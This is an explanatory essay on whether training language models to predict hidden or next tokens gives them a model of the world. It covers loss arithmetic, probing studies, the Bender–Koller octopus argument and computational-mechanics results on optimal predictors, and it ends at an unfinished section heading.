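# Does learning to predict data produce a model of the world?

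## Learning by predicting hidden parts of data

Self-supervised learning trains AI systems on raw text, images or video, without labels from people. The training program hides part of each example, the system predicts the hidden part from the rest, and the program compares the prediction with the original. Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, are first trained this way. People disagree about whether such training gives a system a model of the world, partly because they mean different things by "model of the world".

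Supervised learning, the older approach, needs a person to label every example with the right answer, such as "cow" for a photo or "spam" for an email. A system that learns by prediction doesn't need these labels because the data already contain the answers. If the system has to predict a word removed from a sentence, for example, the right answer is the original word. In *Self-supervised learning* (2021), Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and his colleague Ishan Misra described the general method as predicting any hidden part of the input from any part the system can observe. The hidden part may be the next second of a video, a patch of a photograph or a word in the middle of a sentence.

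In *A Path Towards Human-Level AI*, a set of lecture slides, LeCun (2022) repeated the formula and added rough quantities. Learning from rewards supplies a few bits of feedback on some examples, supervised learning supplies 10 to 10,000 bits per example, and predicting video frames supplies millions. But these figures measure the size of the answer, and neighbouring pixels largely repeat one another, so a model may learn less than a million bits about the world from a million bits of video.

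### One sentence, predicted two ways

A language model processes text as tokens, which are often pieces of words. For simplicity, we can treat each word in the sentence "The cat chases the mouse" as one token. The model turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that training adjusts, and passes these lists through a transformer, a neural network whose layers update each token's list with information from other tokens. The intermediate numbers are called activations. The network then gives every token in its vocabulary a score and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

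In autoregressive prediction, the model predicts each token from the tokens before it, so one sentence provides several training examples. The probabilities below are invented to make the arithmetic easy.

| Tokens the model receives | True next token | Probability the model gave it | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | cat | 1/64 | 6 bits |
| The cat | chases | 1/16 | 4 bits |
| The cat chases | the | 1/2 | 1 bit |
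| The cat chases the | mouse | 1/4 | 2 bits |

A token's surprise is the negative base-2 logarithm of its predicted probability, so a probability of 1/4 gives 2 bits. The cross-entropy loss is the average surprise, which here is (6 + 4 + 1 + 2) / 4 = 3.25 bits per token, or about 2.25 nats with natural logarithms. Training adjusts the network's weights slightly to lower this loss, then repeats the process on more text. The loss cannot fall to zero on real text because the same words can be followed by different tokens.

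The loss here depends only on the probability the model gave the true token. A model that put its remaining 3/4 on "moon" would have the same loss of 2 bits for "mouse" as one that spread it over "rat", "bird" and "ball". The difference between these predictions affects the loss only across many other sentences.

Multiplying the four probabilities gives 1/8192, the probability of the whole continuation after "The". This calculation uses the chain rule of probability, under which the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its elements, each given the ones before. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) uses this rule to define the language-modelling objective. Exercises that each concern a single token therefore combine to score the model's distribution over entire texts.

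Masked prediction hides tokens in any position and leaves the rest visible on both sides. The model might receive "The cat [blank] the mouse" and output probabilities for the blank. Because it can see "mouse", it might give "chases" a probability of 1/4 where the autoregressive model gave 1/16, for a loss of 2 bits instead of 4. The loss counts only the hidden positions. BERT, a language model from Google, made the method popular for text. Autoregressive models have a practical advantage in generating text, because software can draw a token from the model's probabilities, append it to the text and repeat. Masked prediction has no built-in order for generating tokens.

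Meta AI illustrates masking with a sentence about one animal chasing another in the savanna, with both animals' names hidden. Lions or cheetahs fit the first blank, and antelopes or wildebeest fit the second. If the chase were in a kitchen, a cat and a mouse would fit better. LeCun and Misra conclude that the system learns to represent the meaning of words and of whole texts. The example supports a weaker conclusion, because a system can lower its loss by using information about animals and their habitats, or just by using the statistic that "savanna" and "lion" tend to occur together.

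Both methods rely on a finite list of possible answers. A vocabulary provides one for text, but nobody can list every possible image. Latent prediction instead uses a network called an encoder to convert the hidden part into a list of numbers, called a representation, and the system predicts that representation rather than the pixels or words. LeCun favors a version called the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) because its encoder can drop details that no one could predict. But because training also changes the encoder, the encoder can end up producing the same output for every input, which makes the prediction perfect and the representation useless. Researchers call this collapse. They counter it by pushing apart the representations of unrelated inputs, or by adding penalties that keep the representations varied. A low loss in latent prediction is therefore not evidence of learning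 unless someone has also checked what information the representations keep.

Pretraining is the long first phase of training, on broad data. Language models then usually undergo reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers or actions and training makes those that earn high rewards more likely. Zhu expects training on interaction to strengthen whatever model of the world pretraining has produced. When a finished chatbot solves a problem, the ability may come from prediction, from the later rewards or from both. Small models trained only to predict are cleaner tests of what prediction produces.

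### State, world model and four separate claims

The state of a process is the set of facts about it at one moment that determine the probabilities of everything it does next. Once the state is known, earlier history doesn't improve the prediction. In tic-tac-toe, the state is the contents of the nine squares, and the number of marks shows whose turn it is. If the data are records of real games, the state also includes the players' skill, because it changes the odds of the next move. Data usually show the state only indirectly. For example, a game record might list the moves without showing the board. If the squares are numbered 1 to 9, row by row from the top left, a record that begins "5 1 9 3" means that X took the centre, O the top left corner, X the bottom right and O the top right.

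A world model is internal structure that represents the state of the process that generates the data and how that state changes. If someone trains a network to predict the next move in records of tic-tac-toe games and then says the network has a world model of tic-tac-toe, they could mean any of four things.

Having a world model could mean that the state of the world can be decoded from a network's activations. Researchers test this with a probe, a small model that they train to read a chosen quantity from the activations, such as the content of square 5 on a game board. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) gives a precise definition. Let α be the process that turns the world into data, f₁ the part of the network that turns data into activations, and g the probe. The activations contain a world model if φ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α, where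 φ is a function that maps the world directly to a simplified description of it. In the board example, this means that probing the network gives the same board as looking at the real one. Both φ and g must come from classes of simple functions fixed in advance, since a powerful enough probe could work out the board by itself.

Li and colleagues add two conditions to rule out trivial cases. The model counts as "learned" only if no equally simple function can compute the same description directly from the input, and as "emergent" only if the output does not already contain that description. Tic-tac-toe fails the first condition. Marks never move, so X holds square 5 exactly when 5 appears at an odd position in the move record, and a linear probe on the raw moves can detect this. The Othello board is harder to recover this way because discs can change colour after a player has placed them.

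A stronger claim is that the network uses the state. Li and colleagues point out that a network could represent the board perfectly in some of its activations and compute its output entirely from others. Researchers can test the claim with an activation intervention. After "5 1 9 3", they alter the activations so that the probe reads square 2 as occupied. If the network uses that board, it should stop predicting 2 as the next move.

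Information can sometimes be decoded from a language model that makes little use of it. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) placed the names of fruits on a hidden grid and gave models a random walk of 48 to 80 steps between neighbouring fruits. The models also received a few pairs of fruits lying two steps apart in one direction, and had to apply the same move to a new fruit. Lepori and colleagues had earlier found that models fail at this task. When Matsutani and colleagues put up to 32 solved examples before the question, each with the fruits in different places, accuracy rose in all three Qwen3 models that they studied most closely. A probe recovered which fruits were neighbours about equally well with and without the examples, but erasing the decoded map damaged the answers more when the examples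 were present, relative to erasing the same number of random directions. The examples led the models to use a map they already had. The researchers acknowledge a gap in this comparison, which is that they did not test the effect of erasing other information relevant to the task.

Someone may also mean that the model is coherent across situations. The records "5 1 9 3" and "9 3 5 1" lead to the same position, so a network that represents a single board should allow the same moves after both. A collection of local rules, each reliable for familiar openings, might predict nearly every recorded game correctly and still treat these two records differently. Quanta Magazine describes a language model that gave almost perfect directions in Manhattan but did far worse after researchers closed 1% of the streets. Coherence can also be partial. Li and colleagues allow for "local" world models that work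 only on some kinds of input, and they suspect that a general-purpose system will have local models at best.

The last claim is that the model can predict what would follow from an action. After "5 1 9 3", O threatens to complete the top row, so competent players of X nearly always take square 2. A network can learn to predict that move from the players' habit. If X plays 4 instead, O takes square 2 and wins, but records of competent play rarely show this. Zhu distinguishes p(next observation | history) from p(next observation | history, action). A predictor of the first kind averages over the actions people took in the data, which limits its value for choosing a move. Li and colleagues deliberately leave the effects of actions out of their definition, so a network can fully satisfy it without supporting this claim.

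Good behaviour does not guarantee internal structure either. The nine squares in tic-tac-toe can fill up in only 362,880 orders, so a program could store every sequence of moves in a lookup table with the resulting board. The table would predict each next board perfectly, handle unusual moves correctly and give the same answer for different sequences that lead to the same position. Li and colleagues use this example to argue that accuracy alone should not count as having a model of the game.

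### Rival definitions

The idea is much older than neural networks that predict text. In *The Nature of Explanation*, the psychologist Kenneth Craik (1943) proposed that an organism carries in its head a "small-scale model" of external reality "and of its own possible actions", and can therefore try out alternatives before acting. By a model he meant a physical system whose parts stand in relations similar to those in the process it imitates. His example was Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that looks nothing like the sea but combines oscillations so that its output follows the height of the water. Craik's definition already includes actions and requires a mechanism that runs, so a readable snapshot of the present state would not satisfy it.

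In reinforcement learning, a world model predicts the effects of actions. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, built an agent for simple video games from three components. The first compressed each frame into a short list of numbers. The second predicted the probabilities of the next list from the current one, the agent's action and a memory of earlier events. The third, a small controller, chose the actions. In a shooting game, the controller could learn entirely inside the predictor's simulated frames before playing the real game. A survey also titled *World Models* (2026) still defines the term by how an environment changes and how those changes depend on an agent's actions. In this usage, the entire simulator is the world model because its designers built it to be one. Li and colleagues remark that such a network need not contain a world model in their sense.

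Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, asks for more than any of these. *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models of the world* defines world models as persistent, stable and updatable internal representations of some set of things. His standard example is a chess program, which stores which piece is on which square, updates the record after every move and keeps past positions, because repeating a position three times draws the game. In *Marcus weighs in (mostly) for LeCun*, he adds that a world model must be full of "explicit, structured, directly retrievable knowledge" about time, space, causality, people and objects, and he rejects LeCun's JEPA as one more opaque network. His disagreement with people who use probes is therefore partly about the definition of a world model. They could agree with him on every measurement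 of a network that tracks all nine squares and uses them to choose its moves, and he could still deny that it has a world model, because nobody can look up square 5 in it as they would an entry in a database.

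## The argument that good prediction requires understanding

Many people expect a good text predictor to contain a world model because of an argument that began long before anyone could train such a system. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, Claude Shannon (1951) asked a subject to guess an unfamiliar passage one letter at a time, counting the space as a 27th letter. After a wrong guess, Shannon supplied the right letter and the subject moved on to the next. In one passage of 129 letters, the subject guessed 89 correctly, or 69%, and made most of the mistakes at the beginnings of words and syllables. In another experiment, the subject kept guessing until each letter was right, and got 79 of 102 letters on the first guess.

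Shannon used such scores to estimate the entropy of English, which is the average surprise that remains even for the best possible predictor. It would be 4.76 bits per letter if all 27 symbols were equally likely. He put it at roughly one bit for a reader who can see the preceding 100 letters. Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii's *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment* quotes his figure as 1.3 bits and notes that it came from a single subject, so it is a rough estimate. Shannon credited the guesser's success to knowledge of words, idioms, clichés and grammar, and did not claim that the guesser had to picture the scene. In one of his passages, which describes a reading lamp on a desk, the subject missed all four letters of "shed" and the first three of "glow", so knowing what lamps do doesn't seem to have helped much there.

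Guessing also compresses the text. Shannon replaced every correctly guessed letter with a dash and observed that an identical guesser could restore the original from the shorter version. Modern compressors can do the same with probabilities, using arithmetic coding. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first tokens in proportion to their probabilities. It keeps the part that belongs to the actual token, divides that part among the possible second tokens, and so on. For "The cat chases the mouse", the model's probabilities after "The" multiply to 1/8192, which is the width of the final interval. Identifying an interval that narrow takes about 13 binary digits, which matches the four tokens' total surprise of 13 bits. A decoder with the same model can repeat the divisions and recover the sentence.

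In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) therefore treat the training of language models as training in compression. They tested Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters. It compressed a billion bytes of Wikipedia to 8.3% of their size, compared with 32.3% for the common program gzip. Although Chinchilla was trained mostly on text, it also compressed patches of photographs to less than half their size, compared with 58.5% for the image format PNG. But when the researchers gave it the left half of each row of a photograph and had it generate the rest, the result was incoherent, though treating every row separately made the task harder. Even so, a model can evidently compress images well by learning which pixel values tend to follow others, without being able to continue the picture.

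Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and then its chief scientist, argued that a network that compresses text well must learn about the process that produced it. He made the argument in a conversation with Jensen Huang of NVIDIA the day after the release of GPT-4, transcribed as *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), in which he called text "a projection of the world". His example was a detective novel in which the detective gathers everyone on the last page and announces the name of the criminal, which the model has to predict. Sutskever held that predicting such words better means understanding the text better. He had some evidence from work at OpenAI before the first GPT model, when researchers trained a small network to predict the next character of Amazon reviews and found a single neuron in it that corresponded to whether the review was favourable.

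In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) argued that a predictor may need to be more capable than the people whose writing it predicts. Suppose a web page lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors. Someone can easily write "8051, 83, 97" by picking 83 and 97 and multiplying them. Predicting "83" after "8051" requires factoring the number, which is much harder when the primes are large. Yudkowsky also argued that a person can make a slip without knowing why, but predicting the slip requires knowing a good deal about the person. He added that an author may revise a page for days, but a language model has to predict each word in one pass through its layers.

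Yudkowsky concluded that the models' training task is harder than "being an actual human". Commenters on the post objected that this compares perfect performance at predicting text with ordinary performance at being human. Human tasks also leave room for improvement, since nobody plays perfect chess. Yudkowsky's defenders say his point was a more modest one, which survives the objection. Predictors can keep lowering their loss after they reach human ability, so the fact that humans wrote the data doesn't by itself limit what a system can learn from it. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Sutskever also rejected the idea of such a limit. These arguments don't show how far past human ability any particular system will get.

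*Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the example of a transcript in which a student asks a physics professor a question and the professor thinks in silence before answering. The page argues that an AI that can predict a physicist's novel answer the first time it appears must be able to reason about physics at least as well as the professor. That may well be true, but it leaves open whether training produces such an AI. A model can also lower its loss on the professor's answer without working out any new physics, because many of the words will be predictable from grammar and textbooks.

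The examples rest on the same five premises:

1. The loss equals the entropy of the data plus the divergence of the model from the true probabilities, so a lower loss means better probabilities.
2. Some predictions depend on facts that the nearby text doesn't show.
3. A finite model cannot store an answer for every possible text.
4. The compact way to compute the answers is to model what produced the data.
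5. Training finds that way.

If all five premises hold, a good enough predictor contains a model of the process behind its data. Having such a model may not amount to understanding. *Beyond World Models* (2025) uses cases from philosophy to argue that a system could represent the states of a world and the changes between them and still lack parts of what people mean by understanding. The premises are hard to establish even for the weaker conclusion that the predictor contains a world model.

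### Lower loss and better probabilities

Let p be the true probabilities of the next token and q the model's. The expected loss is

H(p, q) = H(p) + D(p‖q),

where H(p) is the entropy and D(p‖q), the divergence, is the extra surprise that comes from using q instead of p. The divergence is zero if the two agree and positive otherwise. Suppose that "The cat chases the" continues with "mouse" half the time, and with "bird" and "ball" a quarter of the time each. The entropy is 1.5 bits. A model that gives "mouse" 1/4, "bird" 1/4 and "ball" 1/2 has an expected loss of 1.75 bits, so its divergence is 0.25 bits. No amount of training can remove the other 1.5. Sutskever allowed for this in a talk recorded by Stanford eCorner (2023), where he said that a predictor "can't see the future" but can narrow down the possibilities.

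The equation is undisputed, but the loss is an average over contexts, weighted by how often they occur. A model can therefore get better at recipes and worse at chess while its loss falls. Contexts that never occur in the data, such as blunders in records of competent tic-tac-toe, have no weight. A perfect predictor must be right in every context that can occur, however rare, but an actual model can be badly wrong in some of them with almost no effect on its average loss. If it uses 10 more bits than necessary on a situation that comes up once in a million tokens, its average loss rises by 0.00001 bits per token.

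Yudkowsky's list of primes shows how much a perfect predictor and an actual one can differ. If each prime has 100 digits, the perfect predictor factors the product and predicts the first factor with no surprise. A model that can't factor must spread its probability over roughly 10⁹⁷ candidates, so its surprise is about 320 bits. Yudkowsky expected GPT to fail at this for primes of any significant size. So a proof that the perfect predictor must have some ability is no evidence that a trained network has it. Supporters can answer that they only need models with lower loss to generally contain more knowledge of the world. This is a reasonable claim, but it doesn't follow from the equation, since the same reduction in loss could come from predicting spelling better.

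### Facts that the nearby text doesn't show

*Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) gives the example of a scene set in a bar. A model that uses only the last few words has no access to the earlier mention of the bar, and might continue with "three course menu". The paper represents this earlier information as a hidden context for each document that alters the next-token probabilities, and it splits the prediction into one function for short-range patterns and another for the context. The example shows that distant information matters, but the model needs little more than the topic here. It could predict correctly from a few words associated with bars, without representing who is sitting where.

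Predicting the detective's announcement or the professor's answer takes much more, but it is doubtful how much ordinary text resembles them. In one of Shannon's experiments, a subject who saw no preceding letters would have guessed the next letter correctly on the first try about 18 times in 100. With seven preceding letters the score was 66, and with a hundred it was 80. These scores are noisy, with only 100 samples at each length. Most of the improvement came from the nearest letters, and Shannon remarked that good prediction generally requires only a fairly small number of preceding letters.

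These numbers are compatible with the argument. Once a model has learned spelling, grammar and common phrases, it can't improve much more on those, so further progress has to come from predictions that depend on something else. But no model of the world can remove all the remaining uncertainty. If an author tossed a coin to choose a character's name and nothing earlier in the text hints at the result, the uncertainty about the name is part of the text's entropy.

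### Storing answers

Shannon described how a lookup table could replace the guesser in predicting text. Someone would ask the guesser in advance for the next letter after every possible sequence of N letters and record the answers. The table would have 27ᴺ rows, which is about 200 trillion for sequences of 10 letters and about 10¹⁴³ for sequences of 100. The latter far exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe, so a complete table is impossible for English, though it is feasible for tic-tac-toe.

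But a model doesn't need a complete table, because nearly all those sequences are gibberish that nobody will ever write. A program could store common phrases, use a shorter context when the full one is new, and copy names from earlier in the document. Gzip similarly finds repeated strings, and Delétang and colleagues show how to turn it into a predictor by comparing the compressed lengths of possible continuations. There are many ways to predict text moderately well without either a full table or a model of the world.

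The size of current networks makes it look even more plausible that they are storing their training data. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes. When Delétang and colleagues counted the model as part of the compressed file, the file for one gigabyte of Wikipedia was about 140 times the size of the original text. A network can therefore have a low loss without being a short description of the data.

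A good reply to this uses another way of counting, called prequential coding, which adds the size of the training program to the model's loss on each piece of text when it first meets it. The weights add nothing to the total, because the decoder can rebuild them by running the same training. A system that only memorises does no better on new text, so each new piece adds its full length to the total. If a network reads varied text once and its loss on new text keeps falling, it must have found regularities that carry over. That rules out pure memorisation, which is also the point of the physics page's remark that rote learning doesn't get a predictor very far. It doesn't show whether the regularities concern the world or the way people write.

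### Modelling the source of the data

Theory gives some support to the idea that the compact way to predict data is to model its source. The Solomonoff predictor, an idealised method from the 1960s, combines the forecasts of every possible program. A program of length L bits gets a starting weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so shorter programs count more. As a result, the predictor's total surprise on a sequence, measured in bits, exceeds that of any one program by no more than the program's length. If a 1,000-bit program captures the process that generates the data, the Solomonoff predictor's total surprise will be at most 1,000 bits higher than that program's, even over a trillion tokens.

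No computer can run this method exactly, and training a neural network differs from it because the loss contains no term for the length of the program. A short program and a long one that make the same predictions therefore score equally. If networks favour the short one, that preference, which researchers call an inductive bias, must come from their design or the training procedure.

A short description of how data was produced may also be useless for predicting it. "Choose two primes and multiply them" fully describes how someone made Yudkowsky's list, but a model that knows this still can't produce the factors in time. Transformers do a fixed amount of computation for each token. If simulating the source takes more than that, the best available predictor has to use shortcuts, which may not resemble the source.

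Different mechanisms can give the same outputs even when computation is plentiful. The oscillations in Lord Kelvin's tide predictor have periods that match motions of the Moon and the Sun, so the machine reflects something about the causes of tides, but no part of it represents gravity or water. Anyone who saw only its forecasts couldn't tell it from a machine that simulated both. Researchers have tested the same concern on a network trained on the orbits of planets. In general, outputs can show at most that a system preserves the distinctions that matter for prediction, not that it represents them as a physicist would.

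A perfect predictor, whatever its mechanism, has to treat two situations differently if they lead to different probabilities for what comes next. The theory of causal states makes this claim precise.

### The octopus on the cable

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller think a system can predict text very well and still have no access to what the text is about. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), they imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and sending each other messages over an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands but is very good at statistics, and over time it learns to predict B's replies very accurately. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

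The octopus can manage small talk. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, it replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to say that to similar messages. Then an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus can't give a useful answer, because it can't connect the words "bear" and "stick" to actual bears and sticks.

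Their conclusion depends on defining meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, which usually concern things outside language, and understanding as recovering the intent from the expression. The octopus never sees an expression paired with an intent, so they argue that it has too little to learn the relation from. They make a similar point about a model trained on Java programs with no compiler and no examples of inputs and outputs. A Java program's meaning is the function it computes when it runs, and the model never sees a program run.

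Even without pairs, patterns in people's messages carry information about their intentions and experiences, because both affect what people write. Bender and Koller accept that whatever the octopus learned reflects the islanders' intents, but they think reconstructing those intents from text alone is hopeless. Sutskever disagrees. He points out that networks trained only on text rate red as more similar to orange than to blue. He believes that information about the visible world gets into text slowly, and that a system trained on trillions of words can pick up much of what a person learns by looking.

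The colour example shows that a text predictor can recover relations among things it has never seen, but not that it could point to the red cup on a table, which is closer to what Bender and Koller deny. The two positions are compatible because Li and colleagues' definition of a world model doesn't require the network to connect its words to objects. By that definition, the octopus might have a usable model of the islands and still fail to understand A in Bender and Koller's sense.

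Bender and Koller also predict that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. In *To Dissect an Octopus*, Julian Michael asks why it would, since if the test consists only of messages, nothing obvious stops the octopus from learning the exact function that takes A's messages to B's replies. He also notes that the claim commits them to little, because it requires only that there is some test the octopus would eventually fail. Bender and Koller had given the bear problem to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, which answered "You're not going to get away with this!" The blogger Gwern Branwen later got reasonable-sounding advice from GPT-3, after some work on the prompt. Michael thinks neither result settles much, because the story was meant to illustrate what the octopus lacks, and GPT-3 may have been partly reproducing advice from the National Park Service.

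Another problem with such tests, Michael argues, is that predicting text and stating the truth are different tasks. People mention black sheep more readily than white ones, and "pigs fly" may well be a more common phrase than "pigs walk", so a model that predicted text perfectly would sometimes prefer false statements. BERT's top guesses for the blank in "A robin is not a ___" include "robin" and "bird". Wrong answers like these can mean that a model lacks the fact, or that it has the fact but is predicting what someone would write.

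The octopus thought experiment does point to a limit, since how much a predictor can learn about the world depends on what information its text contains. Two islanders' evening chat may include nothing about how sticks behave when sharpened, whereas the web has survival manuals, accident reports and arguments about both. As Bender and Koller say, the objection also covers only systems trained on text alone, so it is weaker against models that learn from images or from the results of their own actions.

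### How hard training pushes

Even if a model of the plot is the most compact way to predict the murderer's name, training still has to find it, and finding it reduces the loss very little. In a novel of 100,000 tokens with ten suspects, a language model that can't follow the plot gives each suspect a probability of 1/10, so its loss on the culprit's name is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. A language model that uses the plot to predict the name with certainty has a loss of zero there. This difference occurs only once, because after the announcement any language model can copy the name. Averaged over the novel, it is 3.3 / 100,000, or about 0.00003 bits per token.

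A model can save far more bits on punctuation. If the novel has 5,000 commas and the model raises the probability it gives each of them from 0.50 to 0.51, without doing worse elsewhere, it saves about 143 bits, more than forty times the saving from identifying the murderer. Training changes the weights in whatever direction lowers the loss on the current batch of text, so frequent patterns have the most influence, at least at first. Two models whose losses differ by only 0.00003 bits per token would look identical on most charts, even if one identifies the murderer and the other guesses.

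Adding more detective novels doesn't increase the pressure to learn how to identify the culprit. Ten thousand novels offer a total saving of about 33,000 bits, but they also contain a billion tokens, so the saving per token is the same. The pressure increases only if the skill is useful elsewhere, and the best reply from supporters of the argument is that it is. A model that keeps track of who was where and who is lying can use this long before the last page, to predict what the suspects say and what the detective asks next. The same skill helps with court reports, news stories, emails and gossip. If it saves one bit in every 1,000 tokens across the training data, to take an illustrative figure, the gain is 0.001 bits per token, about thirty times the gain from predicting the culprit's name. The pressure to learn a skill therefore depends much more on how widely it applies than on how impressive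 it looks in a single example. Once the model has made the easier improvements to its predictions, such skills also account for more of the remaining divergence.

This reply supports general skills better than it supports the feat in Sutskever's story, because tracking people's whereabouts helps prediction everywhere, while the last steps of an ingenious solution may help only once. Simple rules can also remove part of the prediction loss without any detective work. For example, the first suspect in a detective novel is rarely guilty. If a few rules of this kind raise the culprit's probability from 1/10 to 1/4, only 2 of the original 3.3 bits of loss remain for detective work to reduce.

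The mechanisms that researchers have found in text predictors are at least consistent with this arithmetic. Whether a review is favourable affects its wording throughout, so a network that tracks sentiment predicts many of the words slightly better. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, describes another case, from Anthropic's work on how its model Claude predicts the line breaks in a page of text. Claude represents the number of characters so far in the line as a position on a curve in a six-dimensional space, and compares it with the line's length by what amounts to a rotation. Line breaks come up every few words in such text, so the mechanism often improves Claude's predictions. Claude computes the answer here, whereas a crude predictor would use a table of which tokens tend to precede a break. However, the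 answer is a fact about page layout, not about physics or a murder.

Alexander uses evolution to answer people who say that language models are "just" next-token predictors. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, he argues, but humans doing a maths problem aren't thinking about reproduction. In the same way, training on next tokens can produce internal processes that look nothing like statistics about tokens. He is right that the training objective doesn't limit a system to surface patterns. But by the same analogy, we can't infer a world model from the objective. Evolution also left people with shortcuts and illusions that worked well enough, and training could do the same to language models.

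Sutskever has since emphasized in an interview that current models "generalize dramatically worse than people" (*Ilya Sutskever*, Dwarkesh Podcast). This fits poorly with the simplest version of his argument, because one would expect better generalization if good prediction always came from a faithful model of the source. *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (2026) also states that researchers do not fully understand why token prediction yields broadly useful representations.

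### Mathematics and experiment

The equation that splits the loss into entropy and divergence is a mathematical result, and so is the count that rules out a complete lookup table for English. Neither depends on how a particular network works. The claim that some predictions depend on unstated facts is an observation about text. A few examples establish it, but only measurement can show how much of the loss those predictions account for.

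The premise that modelling the source is the most compact way to predict its data is partly mathematical and partly empirical. For a known process, we can work out mathematically which situations a perfect predictor has to tell apart. Whether a simpler approximation would do almost as well depends on the process, the amount of data and the size of the network, so in practice researchers have to test it.

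Only experiments can test the remaining premise, that training finds such a model. They work best when researchers know the true state of the process and can compare it with the network's internal state, as in the experiments on the board game Othello.

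## What an optimal predictor has to keep track of

If we know the rules of a process, we can calculate how much of the past a perfect predictor has to remember. The method comes from computational mechanics, a theory of structure in random processes that the physicist James Crutchfield and others began to develop in the late 1980s. It puts two histories in the same group, called a causal state, if and only if every possible future, of any length, has the same probability after both.

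Suppose two people play tic-tac-toe by choosing empty squares at random. The records "5 1 9 3" and "9 3 5 1" belong to the same causal state because they lead to the same board, which gives the same probabilities for the rest of the game. Different boards can also share a causal state. If only square 7 is empty and nobody has won, the record can only continue with a 7, whatever marks fill the other squares. A perfect predictor of the moves no longer needs to track those marks, even though they are still part of the board.

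Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999) proved in *Computational Mechanics* that no summary of the past predicts better than the causal state. Any summary that predicts equally well has to make every distinction that the causal states make, though it may also make unnecessary ones, so the causal states are the smallest summary that predicts as well as possible. The current causal state and the next token determine the next causal state, so a predictor can update its state without storing earlier tokens.

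Like the average loss, the theorems ignore histories that have zero probability. The states are called "causal", but Shalizi and Shalizi remark in *Blind Construction of Optimal Nonlinear Recursive Predictors for Discrete Sequences* that it isn't clear whether these states are causal in the strong sense, which concerns what would happen if someone intervened in the process.

### The even process

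The even process is a small example in which the latest token doesn't always reveal the state. It emits 0s and 1s, and every run of 1s between two 0s has an even length, as in 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 1 1 0. After a 0, or after an even number of 1s, it emits 0 or 1 with probability 1/2 each. After an odd number of 1s, it must emit another 1. It therefore has two causal states, "even" and "odd".

The process spends two thirds of its time in the even state, because it moves to the odd state after half of its visits to the even one and always returns at the next token. This means that 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1 = 2/3 of the tokens are 1s. A predictor without memory can do no better than give 1 a probability of 2/3 every time, for an average loss of

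(2/3) log₂(3/2) + (1/3) log₂ 3 ≈ 0.918 bits per token.

A predictor that tracks the parity of the current run has a loss of 1 bit in the even state, where the next token is a fair coin toss, and zero in the odd state. Its average loss is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0 ≈ 0.667 bits, so knowing the state lowers the average loss by about 0.25 bits per token. *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed* gives the same two figures and notes that no source whose memory is limited to any fixed number of recent tokens can generate this process.

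But a predictor with such a memory can come very close to the minimum loss, as the same probabilities show.

| What the predictor remembers | Average loss (bits per token) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.918 |
| The last token | 0.874 |
| The last two tokens | 0.792 |
| The last ten tokens | 0.675 |
| Whether the current run of 1s is even or odd | 0.667 |

A window of ten tokens is inadequate only when all ten are 1s, which happens about once in 32 tokens. The predictor then can't distinguish a run of twelve from a run of thirteen, and gives 0 a probability of 1/3 after both, when the right probabilities are 1/2 after twelve and zero after thirteen. So a predictor can be wrong about every long run and still have an average loss only 0.008 bits above the minimum. Testing a model on long runs of 1s is a much better way to find out whether it tracks parity than measuring its average loss.

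*Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed* also describes the golden mean process, which never emits two 0s in a row and otherwise chooses at random. The loss without memory is again 0.918 bits and the minimum is again 0.667, but here the state is just the last token. So we can't tell from the possible reduction in loss how much a predictor has to remember to achieve it.

### Beliefs about a hidden state

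A predictor that joins the even process in the middle and sees only 1s can't determine whether the state is even or odd. It can still have a belief state, which is the probability distribution over the hidden states given the data so far. Before the first token, the belief is 2/3 for even and 1/3 for odd. Suppose the first token is a 1. The process may have been in the even state and emitted a 1, which has a probability of 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 and puts it in the odd state. Or it may have been in the odd state, which has a probability of 1/3 and puts it in the even state. These are equally likely, so the new belief is 1/2 for each. Another 1 brings the belief back to 2/3 and 1/3, and it keeps alternating until a 0 arrives, after which the state is certainly even.

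In general, let η be the current belief, written as a row of probabilities, and let T⁽ˣ⁾ be a matrix of the probabilities that the process emits token x while moving from one given state to another. The belief after seeing x is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (the sum of the entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾).

This is Bayes' rule, and an ideal observer applies it again at every token.

Predicting a process can take much more memory than generating it. *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed* gives the example of a source with three hidden states, A, B and C. A 1 shows that the source has just moved to C, but after the following 0s it could be in either A or B. Given its transition probabilities, the chance that it is in B is 1/2 after one 0, 2/3 after two, and n/(n+1) after n. Since only B can emit a 1, each of these beliefs about the state gives a different probability for the next token. An optimal predictor therefore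 needs infinitely many belief states, even though the source has only three states.

### A fractal in a transformer

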